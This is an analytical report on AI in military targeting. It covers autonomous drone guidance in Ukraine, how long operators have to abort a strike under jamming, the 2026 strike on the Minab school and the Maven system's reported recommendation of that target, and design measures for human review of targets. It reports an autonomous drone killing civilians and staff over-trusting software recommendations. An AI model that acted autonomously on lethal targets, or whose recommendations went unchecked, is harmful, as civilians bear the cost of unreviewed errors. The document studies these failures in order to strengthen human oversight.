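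The person still made the most important decision, which was to choose the building. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, published by the Institute for the Study of War in June 2025, described this as the general pattern. That choice is a real form of control, but it applies to the scene as it was when the pilot flipped the switch. A tracker follows the truck because the pilot marked it, and will normally keep following it if a child climbs into the cab.

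Use of these weapons has grown quickly. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defence source who said Ukraine had used more than 10,000 of the US-made munitions in three months and that most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting. Accounts differ on how autonomous the Hornet is. Rozouvan cites a Janes reference work that describes it as detecting, tracking and engaging targets autonomously, while RSIS (2026), a Singapore research institute, describes it as homing in semi-autonomously.

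Longer-range drones are also becoming more autonomous. In early 2025, pilots mostly steered Ukraine's Lyutyi drone by hand on its final approach, after studying a plan of 15 to 20 pages. By June 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry was describing drones whose onboard computers take over for that approach, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026).

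### What the hit rates measure

CSIS reports that autonomous guidance raises the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. These figures come from interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, who agreed on them, not from a controlled trial. The lower range is for typical pilots. Highly skilled pilots already succeed 30–50% of the time, so they would gain less. "Success" means landing within a reasonable distance of the object the pilot chose, so a strike counts even if the pilot chose the wrong target, such as a truckload of pipe.

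Reported results for the HX-2, an attack drone from the German company Helsing, differ widely. Militarnyi's *WELT* cites a German newspaper's figure of 35% accuracy in Ukraine and the company's reply that the drone hit close to 100% of its targets in trials in Germany, Britain and Kenya. Kohanets and Frolova's *Bundeswehr Moves on $1.04 Billion AI Drone Order After 90% Hit Rate* reports that the head of Germany's armed forces cited a hit rate of more than 90% in recent tests.

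A German defence ministry presentation, seen by Bloomberg and described by the Kyiv Post, suggests one reason for the gap. Only 25% of the drones launched in front-line tests by one Ukrainian regiment, and the drones lacked the components for all their intended AI functions, including last-stage guidance. Helsing told DW that the first results of front-line testing with its own staff were encouraging. If the components were missing, a low hit rate in the regiment's tests is weak evidence about AI guidance. The trial results are also limited, because a test range may not include Russian jammers or repainted vehicles.

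Soldiers report more specific failures. In Euromaidan Press' April 2026 article *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, an officer says AI-assisted drones regularly missed tanks that human pilots could see. A National Guard programmer adds that locking on becomes unreliable when the target is only a few pixels wide. A pilot whose unit tried AI targeting told Euromaidan Press that it was "raw" and struggled with vehicles on rough ground. These failures mostly waste drones. A lock that slips from a tank to a passing car is more serious, but a hit rate might count it as an ordinary miss.

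### Seventeen seconds to stop a drone

To call off an attack, an operator needs a working link, a current view of the target area, enough time and somewhere safe to send the weapon. A drone flying at 30 metres per second that locks on to a truck 500 metres away would reach it in about 17 seconds. In that time, someone could walk 25 metres from a farmhouse door to the truck, and a car doing 50 kilometres per hour could cover about 230 metres.

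The operator has only about 12 of the 17 seconds to notice the person, understand what is happening, decide and press the button. CSIS mentions signal delays of two to three seconds. If the drone can accelerate sideways at 10 metres per second squared, moving its path by 20 metres takes another two seconds. An alert operator could react in time, though probably not one who is already setting up the next drone.

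Now put a jammer on the truck. If *L* is the lock-on distance, *R* the radius within which jamming cuts the link, *v* the drone's speed and *d* the signal delay, the time available for a decision is

(*L* − *R*) / *v* − *d*.

With a jamming radius of 300 metres and a delay of three seconds, the results are as follows.

| Lock-on distance | Time to impact | Time until the link fails | Time left to decide |
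| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 m | 10 s | 0 s | none |
| 500 m | 17 s | 7 s | 4 s |
| 1,000 m | 33 s | 23 s | 20 s |
| 2,000 m | 67 s | 57 s | 54 s |

In the 500-metre case, the drone then flies for ten more seconds, and nobody can stop it. Locking on from further away gives the operator longer to decide, but at twice the distance the truck fills a quarter as many pixels, so the operator has a worse picture when committing the drone. The scene also has more time to change before the drone arrives. CSIS puts the average lock-on range in combat at about a kilometre, up from 300 metres.

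A force could program its drones to break off whenever the link fails, but then any cheap jammer would protect the truck, and the main reason for buying the guidance would disappear. Jamming therefore encourages autonomy and also removes the means of stopping it, because the signal the pilot uses to steer would also carry the order to abort. Autonomy creates a similar problem for defenders. According to UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*, jamming over Kyiv stops Russian attack drones that rely on radio or GPS, but autonomous ones still get through.

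Fibre-optic drones are another way to counter jamming, and they keep the pilot in control because a thin cable trailing behind the drone carries the video and commands. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that they now make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. So jamming alone does not force an army to give up the ability to abort a strike. But each fibre-optic drone still needs a pilot, and Ukraine also wants autonomy because it is short of soldiers.

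Even with a perfect link, an operator who calls off a strike needs somewhere to send the weapon. A one-way attack drone can hit an empty field instead if there is one nearby, but over a town the only alternative may be another street. A drone that drops bombs can keep its bomb and fly home. Aborting a Patriot interceptor does no harm if the incoming missile is a false track, but it could be disastrous if the missile is real.

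### Munitions that search an area

With last-stage guidance, a person sees the target before handing over control, but a munition that searches an area may launch before its target has arrived there. CSIS describes a Ukrainian kit called ZIR that can lock on to objects from a kilometre away. Its makers want it to handle the whole attack, and its autopilot can already load a mission to find and attack targets within a set zone without any communication. Its model recognises infantry, tanks and artillery, but also civilian cars, minivans and trucks, so one wrong label can make it target a vehicle it should ignore.

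Choosing the area where such a weapon searches can prevent many of the errors that a reviewer would otherwise catch. In the earlier base-rate example, where one object in 100 was a valid target, only 15% of the detector's alerts were correct. An analyst can discard the false alerts, but a munition that dives on its first alert would hit something other than a valid target 85% of the time. If its crew confined it to a stretch of road where half the objects were valid targets, 95% of the same software's alerts would be correct.

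That holds only while the road stays as the crew last saw it. During a 20-minute search, a car going 60 kilometres per hour can cover 20 kilometres, enough to enter and cross a ten-kilometre square that was empty of civilians at launch. A short time limit therefore protects people whom the crew had no chance to see. A limit of one attack per munition protects them less than it seems to if the crew launches fifty munitions with the same model, because the model may make the same mistake in all fifty.

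On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. The New York Times found that an experimental AI system had, entirely by itself, guided the drone that killed them, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026). Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had caused without a human in the loop. A crew can deliberately send a drone to a petrol station, so the deaths alone do not establish that the software made a mistake. Investigators would need to know what target type and area the crew had set before launch to tell a recognition error from a deliberate attack on civilians.

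## What failed in the strike on the Minab school?

On 28 February 2026, the first morning of Operation Epic Fury, at least one US cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. The strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Staff had planned it in advance, so it went through nomination, validation and approval, a slower process that should give people the most chances to notice a mistake. The Pentagon has not published its findings, and much of the evidence comes from satellite images and from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

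### The morning of the strike

The first strikes on Iran began at 9.45 a.m. local time, according to US officials cited in Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). It was a Saturday, a school day in Iran. Teachers decided to send the children home and phoned their parents, according to a reconstruction by the news agency AP. The provincial governor said the missile struck at 10.45. A father interviewed for The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) said he arrived at about 11.20 and was waiting outside when it hit, so at least one of these times is wrong. In both accounts, the missile struck after the bombing had begun elsewhere, while families were still collecting their children.

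The missile seems to have landed where planners aimed it. A New York Times analysis of satellite images, carried by TribLive, found precise hits on the school and on at least six buildings belonging to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, which had a naval base next door. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact rather than collateral damage from an attack on the base, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

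Counts of the dead vary. According to AP, Iranian state media reported around 150 by the next day and 168 soon afterwards. The Washington Post cited state media in March for at least 175. *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen) cites state media for 168 children and 14 adults, which would make 182. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Minab's prosecutor counted 156, including 120 schoolchildren. Airwars spent months checking names and identified 157 people, including 123 children, and puts the total between 157 and 168. The UN mission also reported 157. The Airwars count is the best supported because it identifies each person, which was hard to do while Iran kept out most foreign journalists and had shut down the internet.

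### A wall, a playground and an old label

The school building used to be part of the naval base. The Post's satellite analysis shows a wall between the school and the base by 2015 and separate entrances by early 2016. *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in the Oman Observer, adds that the watchtowers were gone, a sports field had been painted on the asphalt, and the walls were blue and pink. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* documents that the school also had its own website, so anyone who had looked up the site by name could have found out that it was a school.

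The American target record stayed the same. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains a database of thousands of potential targets, each assigned to an agency that must keep its information current. A person familiar with the process told the Post that the agency responsible for this record was probably either the DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff. Either could have corrected it. But Iran's navy had not been a priority for the DIA, which concentrated on Iranian missiles, China and North Korea, so few people had a reason to review the record.

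Reports differ on how the building was labeled. One of the Post's sources said it was listed as a factory, while Bloomberg's sources said military records described the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Both descriptions may come from different fields of one record. In either case, the officers at Central Command who produced the coordinates used outdated DIA data that marked the building as a military target.

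Part of the problem was the database, MIDB. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, a summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that MIDB dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. A more automated replacement, MARS, is years late. Congress's audit office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. The same investigation found that some target data on Syria was 10 or 20 years old in the mid-2010s. The Minab label may well have been correct when it was entered, but it would stay in the database until someone changed it.

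### The note from 2019

In 2019, an analyst flagged changes at the site in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder. A US official told AP that the analyst had identified the building as a school, but that this information did not spread far enough among the intelligence and military staffs to reach the people developing targets.

The entry then went through several more reviews, but nobody updated it. Senator Tim Kaine (2026) wrote in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". If each reviewer only reread the label, the reviews added no evidence, but they might still have reassured an officer in 2026.

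The Decoder cites a New York Times finding that the imagery used was seven years old. Newer imagery alone might not have saved the school, because an image from 2019 would already have shown the wall, the entrances and the play area. A reviewer also had to ask what the building was for, or compare the image with one taken before the wall went up. Semafor similarly says that in the final checks, a reviewer who started from the military label had little reason to doubt it without an older image beside the current one.

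Several people could have stopped the error at this stage, including the analyst's supervisors, whoever was responsible for the entry, and any reviewer with access to the other tool. The analyst may not have been able to. Kaine asked Hegseth what formal procedures analysts have for reporting a concern about a target, and what review follows.

### Warnings that commanders bypassed

The target-development platform had built-in alerts that prompted users to re-verify outdated intelligence, according to CNN's account as summarised in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Senior commanders bypassed the alerts and approved the strikes. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war, and that this directly contributed to the attack on the school.

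As CNN's sources describe them, these alerts were about the age of the data, unlike the 2019 note, which was about this building. Most military bases are still military bases after ten years, so a commander might reasonably expect most flagged targets to be valid. If a large part of the list carried a flag, the flags would not have shown which entries were wrong.

But rechecking them may not have taken much work. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 first-day targets had alerts, and that comparing old and new images took half an hour per target. That comes to 200 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 25 analysts. The real number of alerts is not public, and a proper review may take much longer. Still, the Israeli military says the two countries spent "thousands of hours" preparing their target lists, and the DIA and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at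 the combatant commands. Commanders could also have held back the flagged targets for a day or two, since buildings do not move.

### Vetting, approval and launch

Target vetting is optional, but it is meant to catch this kind of error. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that no commander would skip it for the first day of a campaign. Three people familiar with the process told the Post that older targets may not have received updated vetting because of the operation's speed and scale. Central Command reviewed its targets beforehand, but it is unclear whether anyone requested formal vetting.

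Semafor reports that people review each target again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they can ask for computer-vision software to compare images pixel by pixel. Nobody has established whether they asked for this before the Minab strike. Officers are also expected to update older DIA data with imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, but the Oman Observer reports that they sometimes do not in the opening days of a war.

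Legal advisers then review targets, and a commander, usually a three-star officer, approves them. The Post could not establish who approved this one. A lawyer who read that the building belonged to a naval base would have found the target lawful, and a collateral damage estimate based on the same label would have left out the children inside. The same wrong label would then have made both checks fail, which is known as a common-cause failure.

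The crew that launched the missile was probably the least able to catch the mistake, because ships fire Tomahawks at coordinates far beyond the crew's view. A drone over Minab at half past ten might have shown children waiting in the yard, but it is unclear whether anyone had one there.

The UN mission gives a somewhat different account of the intelligence. AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that the mission concluded the United States relied on information that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and did not adequately verify it. The mission also faults the failure to update targeting intelligence, so an old label and a recent tip could both have contributed. If there was a tip, someone was considering this site shortly before the strike, which makes it harder to blame the old label alone.

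### How much did AI contribute?

Investigators examined whether AI models were to blame, but in the first weeks officials thought new technology was an unlikely cause and pointed to ordinary human error, according to the Oman Observer. Semafor's sources agreed, saying that the military uses AI mostly for unknown or moving targets and that software would probably have done better here than a human analyst because it can search far more information. A former defence official told the Post it would be surprising if the site had not been on a target list before Maven was involved.

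Bloomberg's sources, who took part in the internal review, later attributed a larger role to the Maven Smart System. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), they said that Maven included the school site among its recommendations for the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted those recommendations too much. Maven had also cut work on the proposed target lists from hours to minutes. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered the attack. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person made the final decision.

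The early and later accounts mostly concern different questions, so both can be true. Officials in March discussed whether AI had mistaken a school for a base, and there is no good evidence that it did. Bloomberg's sources described people who checked less because a system they trusted had recommended the site. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence but can amplify existing failures.

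It is harder to say whether the strike would have happened without Maven, but it easily could have. A similar failure occurred without AI in 1999, when the CIA used outdated maps and identified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and the resulting airstrike killed three people. The CIA's director later told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because staff were spread thin.

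Maven could still have made the error more likely. It can display a label more than ten years old as a current recommendation, with a rank and coordinates. The evidence that this happened at Minab is moderate at best, because it comes from anonymous sources through a second-hand summary. But those sources had seen the internal review, while the officials who said the software was not at fault spoke when the investigation had barely begun. Semafor's claim that AI would have avoided the error is plausible for software set up to look for changes, but by Bloomberg's account, the AI-enabled system in use that day recommended the school.

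### The cuts to civilian protection

In 2022 the Pentagon started a programme to reduce civilian harm, which called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Hegseth also sharply cut the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, an office Congress had ordered the Pentagon to create. Wes Bryant, who used to lead its civilian-harm assessments, told AP that the cuts stopped the office from updating the no-strike lists. Bloomberg's sources said that no civilian-harm specialists assessed the Minab site before the strike, and Bloomberg linked this partly to staff cuts.

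Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties over the past year. That seems likely for the war as a whole but less certain for this building. Bryant, a critic of the administration, says the no-strike list was already known to be out of date when he worked there. The 2019 note had also gone unnoticed during the years the programme was running. The specialists could have added a different question. An analyst checking a target asks whether it is still valid, while a civilian-harm specialist asks who is inside, which in Minab would have led fairly quickly to the school's website.

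Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) lists safeguards that US forces had built up in recent years, including several intelligence sources for each target and teams that advise on the civilian surroundings. It suggests that these safeguards had broken down.

### An inquiry nobody outside has read

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had still not released its findings on the strike as of 26 November 2026. WYSU's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had opened a formal investigation in March, after a preliminary assessment found the United States responsible. A general from outside Central Command led the investigation and submitted a report in April. Central Command then kept the report for further review, although its own officers had produced the coordinates. Admiral Brad Cooper, who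 leads the command, testified in May only that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. President Trump said in the summer that he did not think the United States was behind the strike, though he later accepted that old intelligence or a mistake was possible.

Members of both parties in Congress have asked for the findings. In October, Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth to give a release date by the 26th. Bloomberg reported the same week that senior officials planned to wait until after the November midterm elections. For comparison, after a US drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility and explain what had happened.

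The usual battle damage assessment also stopped early. According to Cohen, analysts finished the first two stages within a week, which pointed to the United States. In the third stage, the DIA normally reviews all the imagery and other intelligence about a strike, but by early July nobody had ordered it. One source said the Pentagon was in "damage control" because a third-stage DIA assessment had contradicted Trump a year earlier about strikes on Iranian nuclear sites. A US official said instead that an independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage and should not involve agencies that might share the blame.

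The official's reason is a fair one for keeping the DIA out of the inquiry, but it does not explain why Central Command, according to Cohen's sources, let only a handful of officers see what the investigators had learned while other commanders were still striking Iran and could have used it. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than whether a person or a machine decides.

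The UN mission reported in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. It found that the United States had acted recklessly, aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object. The White House and the State Department rejected the findings. The Pentagon's report could settle points that the mission could not, including who approved the target, whether anyone vetted it, and how many other targets on the list carried the same warnings.

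### What changed in Maven

Central Command has changed its procedures since the strike. The most detailed account is Bloomberg's, summarised in The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the platform, which can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building has a military or a civilian use. Staff also use more open-source information and follow stricter procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

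A system that compared the Minab entry with public information would very probably have raised a flag, given the website and the business listings that mention the school. But Maven cannot correct the authoritative database. If Maven flags a building and nobody edits the official entry, the correct information will be in one system and the wrong label in another, as happened after 2019. The next planner who takes the target from the database, perhaps at another command, will get the old label.

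Adding more flags also does not address the commanders' decision to bypass the ones they had. The effect of new flags depends on whether someone has to answer them before the target can go forward.

### Which of the four conditions were missing?

The clearest gap was in the use of independent information. It existed in the analyst's note, in recent imagery and on the open internet, but by most accounts the people who reviewed and approved the target worked from the old record.

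Commanders had time to check the target and chose not to use it. The United States picked the day the war began, and no incoming missile forced a decision about this building. Delaying the strike on one address by an hour would have made very little military difference. The deadline came from the wish to strike more than 1,000 targets at once.

The evidence on staff competence is mixed. At least one analyst could recognise a school from above. But Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the jobs. If Bloomberg's sources are right, some of the staff did not know how far to trust Maven. A Maven recommendation was little indication of whether anyone had recently checked the entry it was based on.

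Only people near the top had the authority to refuse. Senior commanders could have held every target with an outdated file, but they used their authority to override the warnings instead. The analyst who had identified the school seven years earlier apparently had no way to put the target on hold until somebody responded.

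## How can decision points be designed so that human review works?

Before the Minab strike, the target databases displayed warnings about old intelligence but still let officers approve the targets. That approval step was a decision point, a place in the targeting cycle where a nominated target waits for someone to approve it. Its designers decide in advance what the reviewer sees, how long the reviewer has, and what happens if the reviewer does nothing. Armed forces have published almost nothing about which designs work in real targeting cells, so the case for each measure rests mostly on past failures, laboratory experiments and arithmetic.

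### Nominations that expire

Staff under pressure to supply targets quickly first updated the entries for missile launchers and aircraft, which threatened US forces most, according to CNN's sources as cited in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. They said many lower-priority entries, including the one for the school in Minab, kept their old data. That order made sense as a way to protect troops, but it left buildings until last, and a building's entry can be wrong for ten years without anyone noticing.

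An expiry date goes further than the warning by blocking any nomination whose newest evidence is older than a set limit. To see what this could prevent, suppose that one military site in 200 passes into civilian use each year. Among 1,000 targets with ten-year-old evidence, about 49 would have changed use, compared with five if the evidence were a year old and probably none if it were a month old.

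The block has to use the date of the evidence rather than the date of the last review, because reviewers revalidated the Minab entry several times without adding anything new. A commander may need to lift a block, but the software should require doing so one target at a time, with a name and a written reason, because blocks that can be lifted 400 at a time with one click are only warnings.

Refreshing 10,000 entries once a year, at half an hour each, takes 5,000 hours, or about three analysts working full time. Refreshing them all in the last week before a war would take 125 analysts. An expiry date also can't catch a site whose use changed a few days ago, or stop an analyst from misidentifying a site as a base in a new image.

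### What the screen shows, and when

By the time a report of the truck at the farm reaches an approving officer, "possible launcher, tubes partly covered" may have become "rocket launcher". One remedy is for the officer's screen to show, beside the label, that a single video model produced it and when, what the first analyst was unsure about, and the date of the last picture of the farm. The screen would also count separate observations rather than reports, so that three copies of one sighting appear as one.

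An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development website, proposes that people say some of this aloud. In its scenario, a recommendation arrives from an ally's model with a confidence score of 0.94, and there are 90 seconds to decide. Under the draft procedure, the operator would read out the recommendation, the score, the name of the model and a flag about where the data came from. The commander would acknowledge each item before authorising anything.

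The procedure takes little effort, and there is some reason to think people would use the information, since the West Point cadets gave more weight to advisers described as well tested. But a score of 0.94 read out firmly can sound like a fact. A reviewer would benefit more from hearing how often objects with that score turned out to be launchers in this kind of terrain. More detail is not always safer. In *Black Box Warfare*, it removed the Israeli participants' extra caution about the software's nominations, whether or not that caution was justified.

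The same article suggests flagging nominations from a model with suspect training data or a recent update. The flag would change the paperwork and prompt a review after the strike, but would not stop the strike itself. This is useful for learning but gives a hurried commander little reason to pause. A Senate bill described in Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) would go further and require staff to send uncertain or anomalous outputs to a person for extra review.

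To counter anchoring, the software can also hide its label until the reviewer has looked at the picture and recorded what it shows. This is probably not enough by itself. Participants in the simulated drone mission gave their own answer first, and most still switched when the robot's answer was different. But the measure does create a record of the disagreement. If the reviewer wrote "pipe" and the model's label is "launcher", the software can send the case to another person instead of letting the reviewer quietly change the answer.

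This step adds perhaps a minute to each nomination, which is practical for proposed strikes but not for every yellow box on a map. A reviewer who knows that the queue contains only proposed targets already knows roughly how the software assessed each picture. Including pictures that nobody nominated would prevent this.

### Why a second reviewer may add little

If two reviewers each miss 10% of bad nominations and their misses are independent, both will miss the same one 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). But if 30% of each reviewer's misses have a shared cause, such as a wrong label in a record they both read, they miss those together, which lets 3% of bad nominations through. Each reviewer's remaining misses, 7% of bad nominations, coincide only by chance, which adds about 0.5% (0.07²). In total, about 3.5% pass, more than three times the 1% expected if the misses were independent.

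In general, if *m* is each reviewer's miss rate and *β* the share of misses with a common cause, the share of bad nominations that get past both is roughly

*βm* + ((1 − *β*)*m*)².

Reliability engineers use the same approximation, called the beta-factor model, for backup pumps and generators. Adding a third reviewer changes the exponent from two to three.

| Misses with a common cause | Pass two reviewers | Pass three reviewers |
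| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| 30% | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

When 30% of reviewers' misses have a shared cause, adding a third reviewer hardly helps, and adding more would not help either, because the 3% of errors with a shared cause get past everyone. Reducing that share from 30% to 10% helps more than adding any number of reviewers.

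The difference adds up over a campaign. The United States and Israel struck 17,000 targets in Iran in 40 days, according to an Airwars count cited by Just Security. If staff reviewed that many nominations and one in ten was bad, two independent reviewers would let about 17 bad ones through. If 30% of the reviewers' misses had shared causes, about 59 would get through. Errors also add up in industrial inspection. In *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026) describe a model that was right about 95% of single pictures but had a 78.5% chance of at least one mistake on an item that took 30 pictures to cover.

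Nobody knows the real value of *β* for any targeting cell, but it is unlikely to be small where everyone works from one fused record. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) raises a related problem in its comments on *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a study it commissioned. When software merges several analyses into one output, the user may be left to judge only whether to trust the system. A second user with the same screen faces the same judgment.

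### A check that starts somewhere else

A second check is independent when it uses different evidence. One reviewer could work from the nomination, while the other gets only coordinates and new imagery and is asked what the place is used for. For the Minab site, the second reviewer would have had to answer that question without seeing how the site was already labeled.

Stadelmann and colleagues give a reason to expect a person and a model to work well together. Models learn statistical patterns instead of causes, so their mistakes tend to differ from people's and can look absurd to a person. An analyst who sees the raw picture should catch a tree labelled as a soldier. But this advantage disappears if the analyst reads only the model's summary, and it shrinks if the second reviewer is another model trained on similar pictures.

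Software can still do part of this work because it can repeat comparisons without fatigue. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts quoted in the Los Angeles Times' investigation suggest automatically comparing targets with public services such as Google Maps and sending anomalies to a person. The image comparison that Semafor describes happens only if a reviewer asks for it, so it doesn't help a reviewer who notices nothing wrong. Running the comparison on every planned target would show the reviewer any anomalies it found, and some of the changes to Maven since Minab may already do this.

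Public maps can also be out of date, and an enemy could label a headquarters as a school. So a mismatch should put the target on hold until a person examines it, but the target should stay on the list. For the truck, different evidence might mean a second drone at a lower angle, which takes time and may expose the drone. In bad weather there may be no second source, so the force has to decide whether one is enough. The ICRC thinks relying on a single system's output is unlikely to satisfy the legal duty to assess all the available information.

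The Cove's draft procedures call for a second approver for strikes where expected civilian harm exceeds a threshold, and for any recommendation that comes from an ally. Each unit would set the threshold, the approver's rank and the longest permitted delay. The draft doesn't require the second approver to see any information the first did not, and without that requirement the second review could lose much of its benefit.

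### No-strike lists that the software enforces

Maven's map outlines schools, hospitals and other no-strike sites in blue. A person who sees the outline can still order a strike there. Crisis Group cites a 2022 New York Times report that US forces had bombed a dam in Syria that was on the no-strike list.

Software could enforce the list by checking whether the weapon's blast radius around each aimpoint overlaps any listed place, and blocking the fire order if it does. Somebody senior still needs a way to lift the block, because a protected place can lose its protection if the enemy fights from it. As with expired data, lifting the block should require a written reason from a named person, preferably someone outside the team that wants the strike.

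The block only works for places on the list, so it would not have saved the Minab school if the list left the school out, which is quite possible given how out of date the list reportedly was. Keeping the list current takes people, and *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Central Command's civilian-harm team has gone from ten people to one. *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon also developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. An assistant may well be good at finding unlisted schools, but one person cannot examine everything it finds in a country the size of Iran.

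A list of places also cannot protect people who are moving. Just Security reports that in November 2023 an Israeli missile hit a car in which a family was fleeing southern Lebanon, killing a grandmother and three granddaughters. No public evidence shows whether AI was involved. Protecting the people in a car depends on somebody looking inside it, or at least seeing who got in.

### Limits on volume

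A reviewer who receives too many target nominations has to spend less time on each one. A cap, such as twelve per shift, puts the excess in a queue instead. The commander can see the queue and add reviewers or drop the least important targets, whereas without a cap the commander would see only that every nomination had been processed.

This review would need a modest number of staff for two countries at war. Seventeen thousand targets in 40 days is 425 a day. If two people each spent half an hour on every target, and each could do six hours of careful review per shift, the work would need about 71 reviewers. That is several times the 20 people in the XVIII Airborne Corps targeting cell, and it would undo some of the staff savings the software is known for.

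No experiment has established a safe cap. Review times also vary widely around the half-hour average, since an isolated radar may take five minutes and a building in a city several hours. Staff can evade a cap by putting ten buildings into one nomination, so the cap has to count aimpoints rather than nominations.

### Five seconds

A more direct way to protect attention is to set a minimum decision time. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon engages. Commanders could waive the rule if the mission required it, as long as Congress was notified. Defensive systems that must respond without delay would be exempt.

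ARI argues that people need about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, and that the benefit of extra time levels off after about seven. One of the two works it cites for this is a laboratory study of how quickly drivers grasp the traffic around an automated car. Noticing where other cars are is much easier than judging whether a truck carries rockets or pipe, so someone reviewing a strike would probably keep benefiting from more time well beyond seven seconds.

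The paper's minimum is five seconds, but it also states that ten seconds or less, as in the Patriot shoot-downs, is too little time for an operator to process and override a recommendation, which makes manual control meaningless. ARI calls the five-second figure deliberately conservative and accepts that time is necessary but not sufficient, since operators also need training, a screen that shows the basis for the recommendation, and commanders who expect them to question it.

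Its better argument is that a legal minimum would make human approval the default, so anyone who wanted to remove it would have to justify doing so. That default would be worth having even if the minimum is set at the wrong number of seconds.

The proposal was not written to cover decision support and does little for it. The 20 seconds that an officer reportedly spent on each Lavender target is four times the proposed minimum, and the people who approved the Minab target had far longer. A reviewer can also wait for the timer to run out without examining anything. For nominations, it would be better if the software accepted a "yes" only after the officer had opened the latest image and answered a question that requires looking at it. Officers will learn to click through that too if the answers are always the same.

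### Making "no" the easy answer

If an officer is called away during a review, the target nomination should lapse. Approvals should lapse too. For example, an approval to strike a truck could expire after 20 minutes, or as soon as the tracker loses the truck under trees, so that somebody has to look again.

Refusing should also take less effort than approving. In many offices, approving takes one click, while refusing requires an explanation. A force could reverse this by requiring the approver to write one sentence giving evidence, other than the software's label, that the target is valid. A refusal would need no reason at first, though analysts would later want one to correct the record.

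Junior staff, such as the analyst who recognised the Minab school in 2019, need something similar. A hold button would let any analyst record a doubt that stayed attached to the target and blocked a strike on it until a named senior person answered in writing.

These defaults mostly raise the reviewer's threshold for approval, so the force catches more bad nominations but also loses or delays more good ones. Good nominations of planned targets are mostly just delayed, because staff can gather more evidence and nominate the site again. With a moving launcher, the chance to strike may be lost. Against an incoming missile, a default of "no" could lead to the deaths of the people the battery is defending.

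### "Could we?" and "should we?"

British targeting doctrine separates two kinds of advice to the commander. According to Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, a legal adviser answers "could we strike it in compliance with international law", while a policy adviser answers "should we?" Summers gives the example of a senior enemy commander in a compound in a crowded district. The identification is sound and the strike is legally viable, but the strike could still divide a coalition, anger a country whose support a peace settlement needs, or lead local people to stop supplying intelligence.

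Separate roles help because people can easily mistake a lawyer's confirmation that a strike is lawful for approval of the strike as a whole. When the lawyer is the only adviser in the room, it may be nobody's job to ask whether the strike is wise. This gap matters more when software ranks targets by value and convenience, because every target on the list comes with reasons to strike it.

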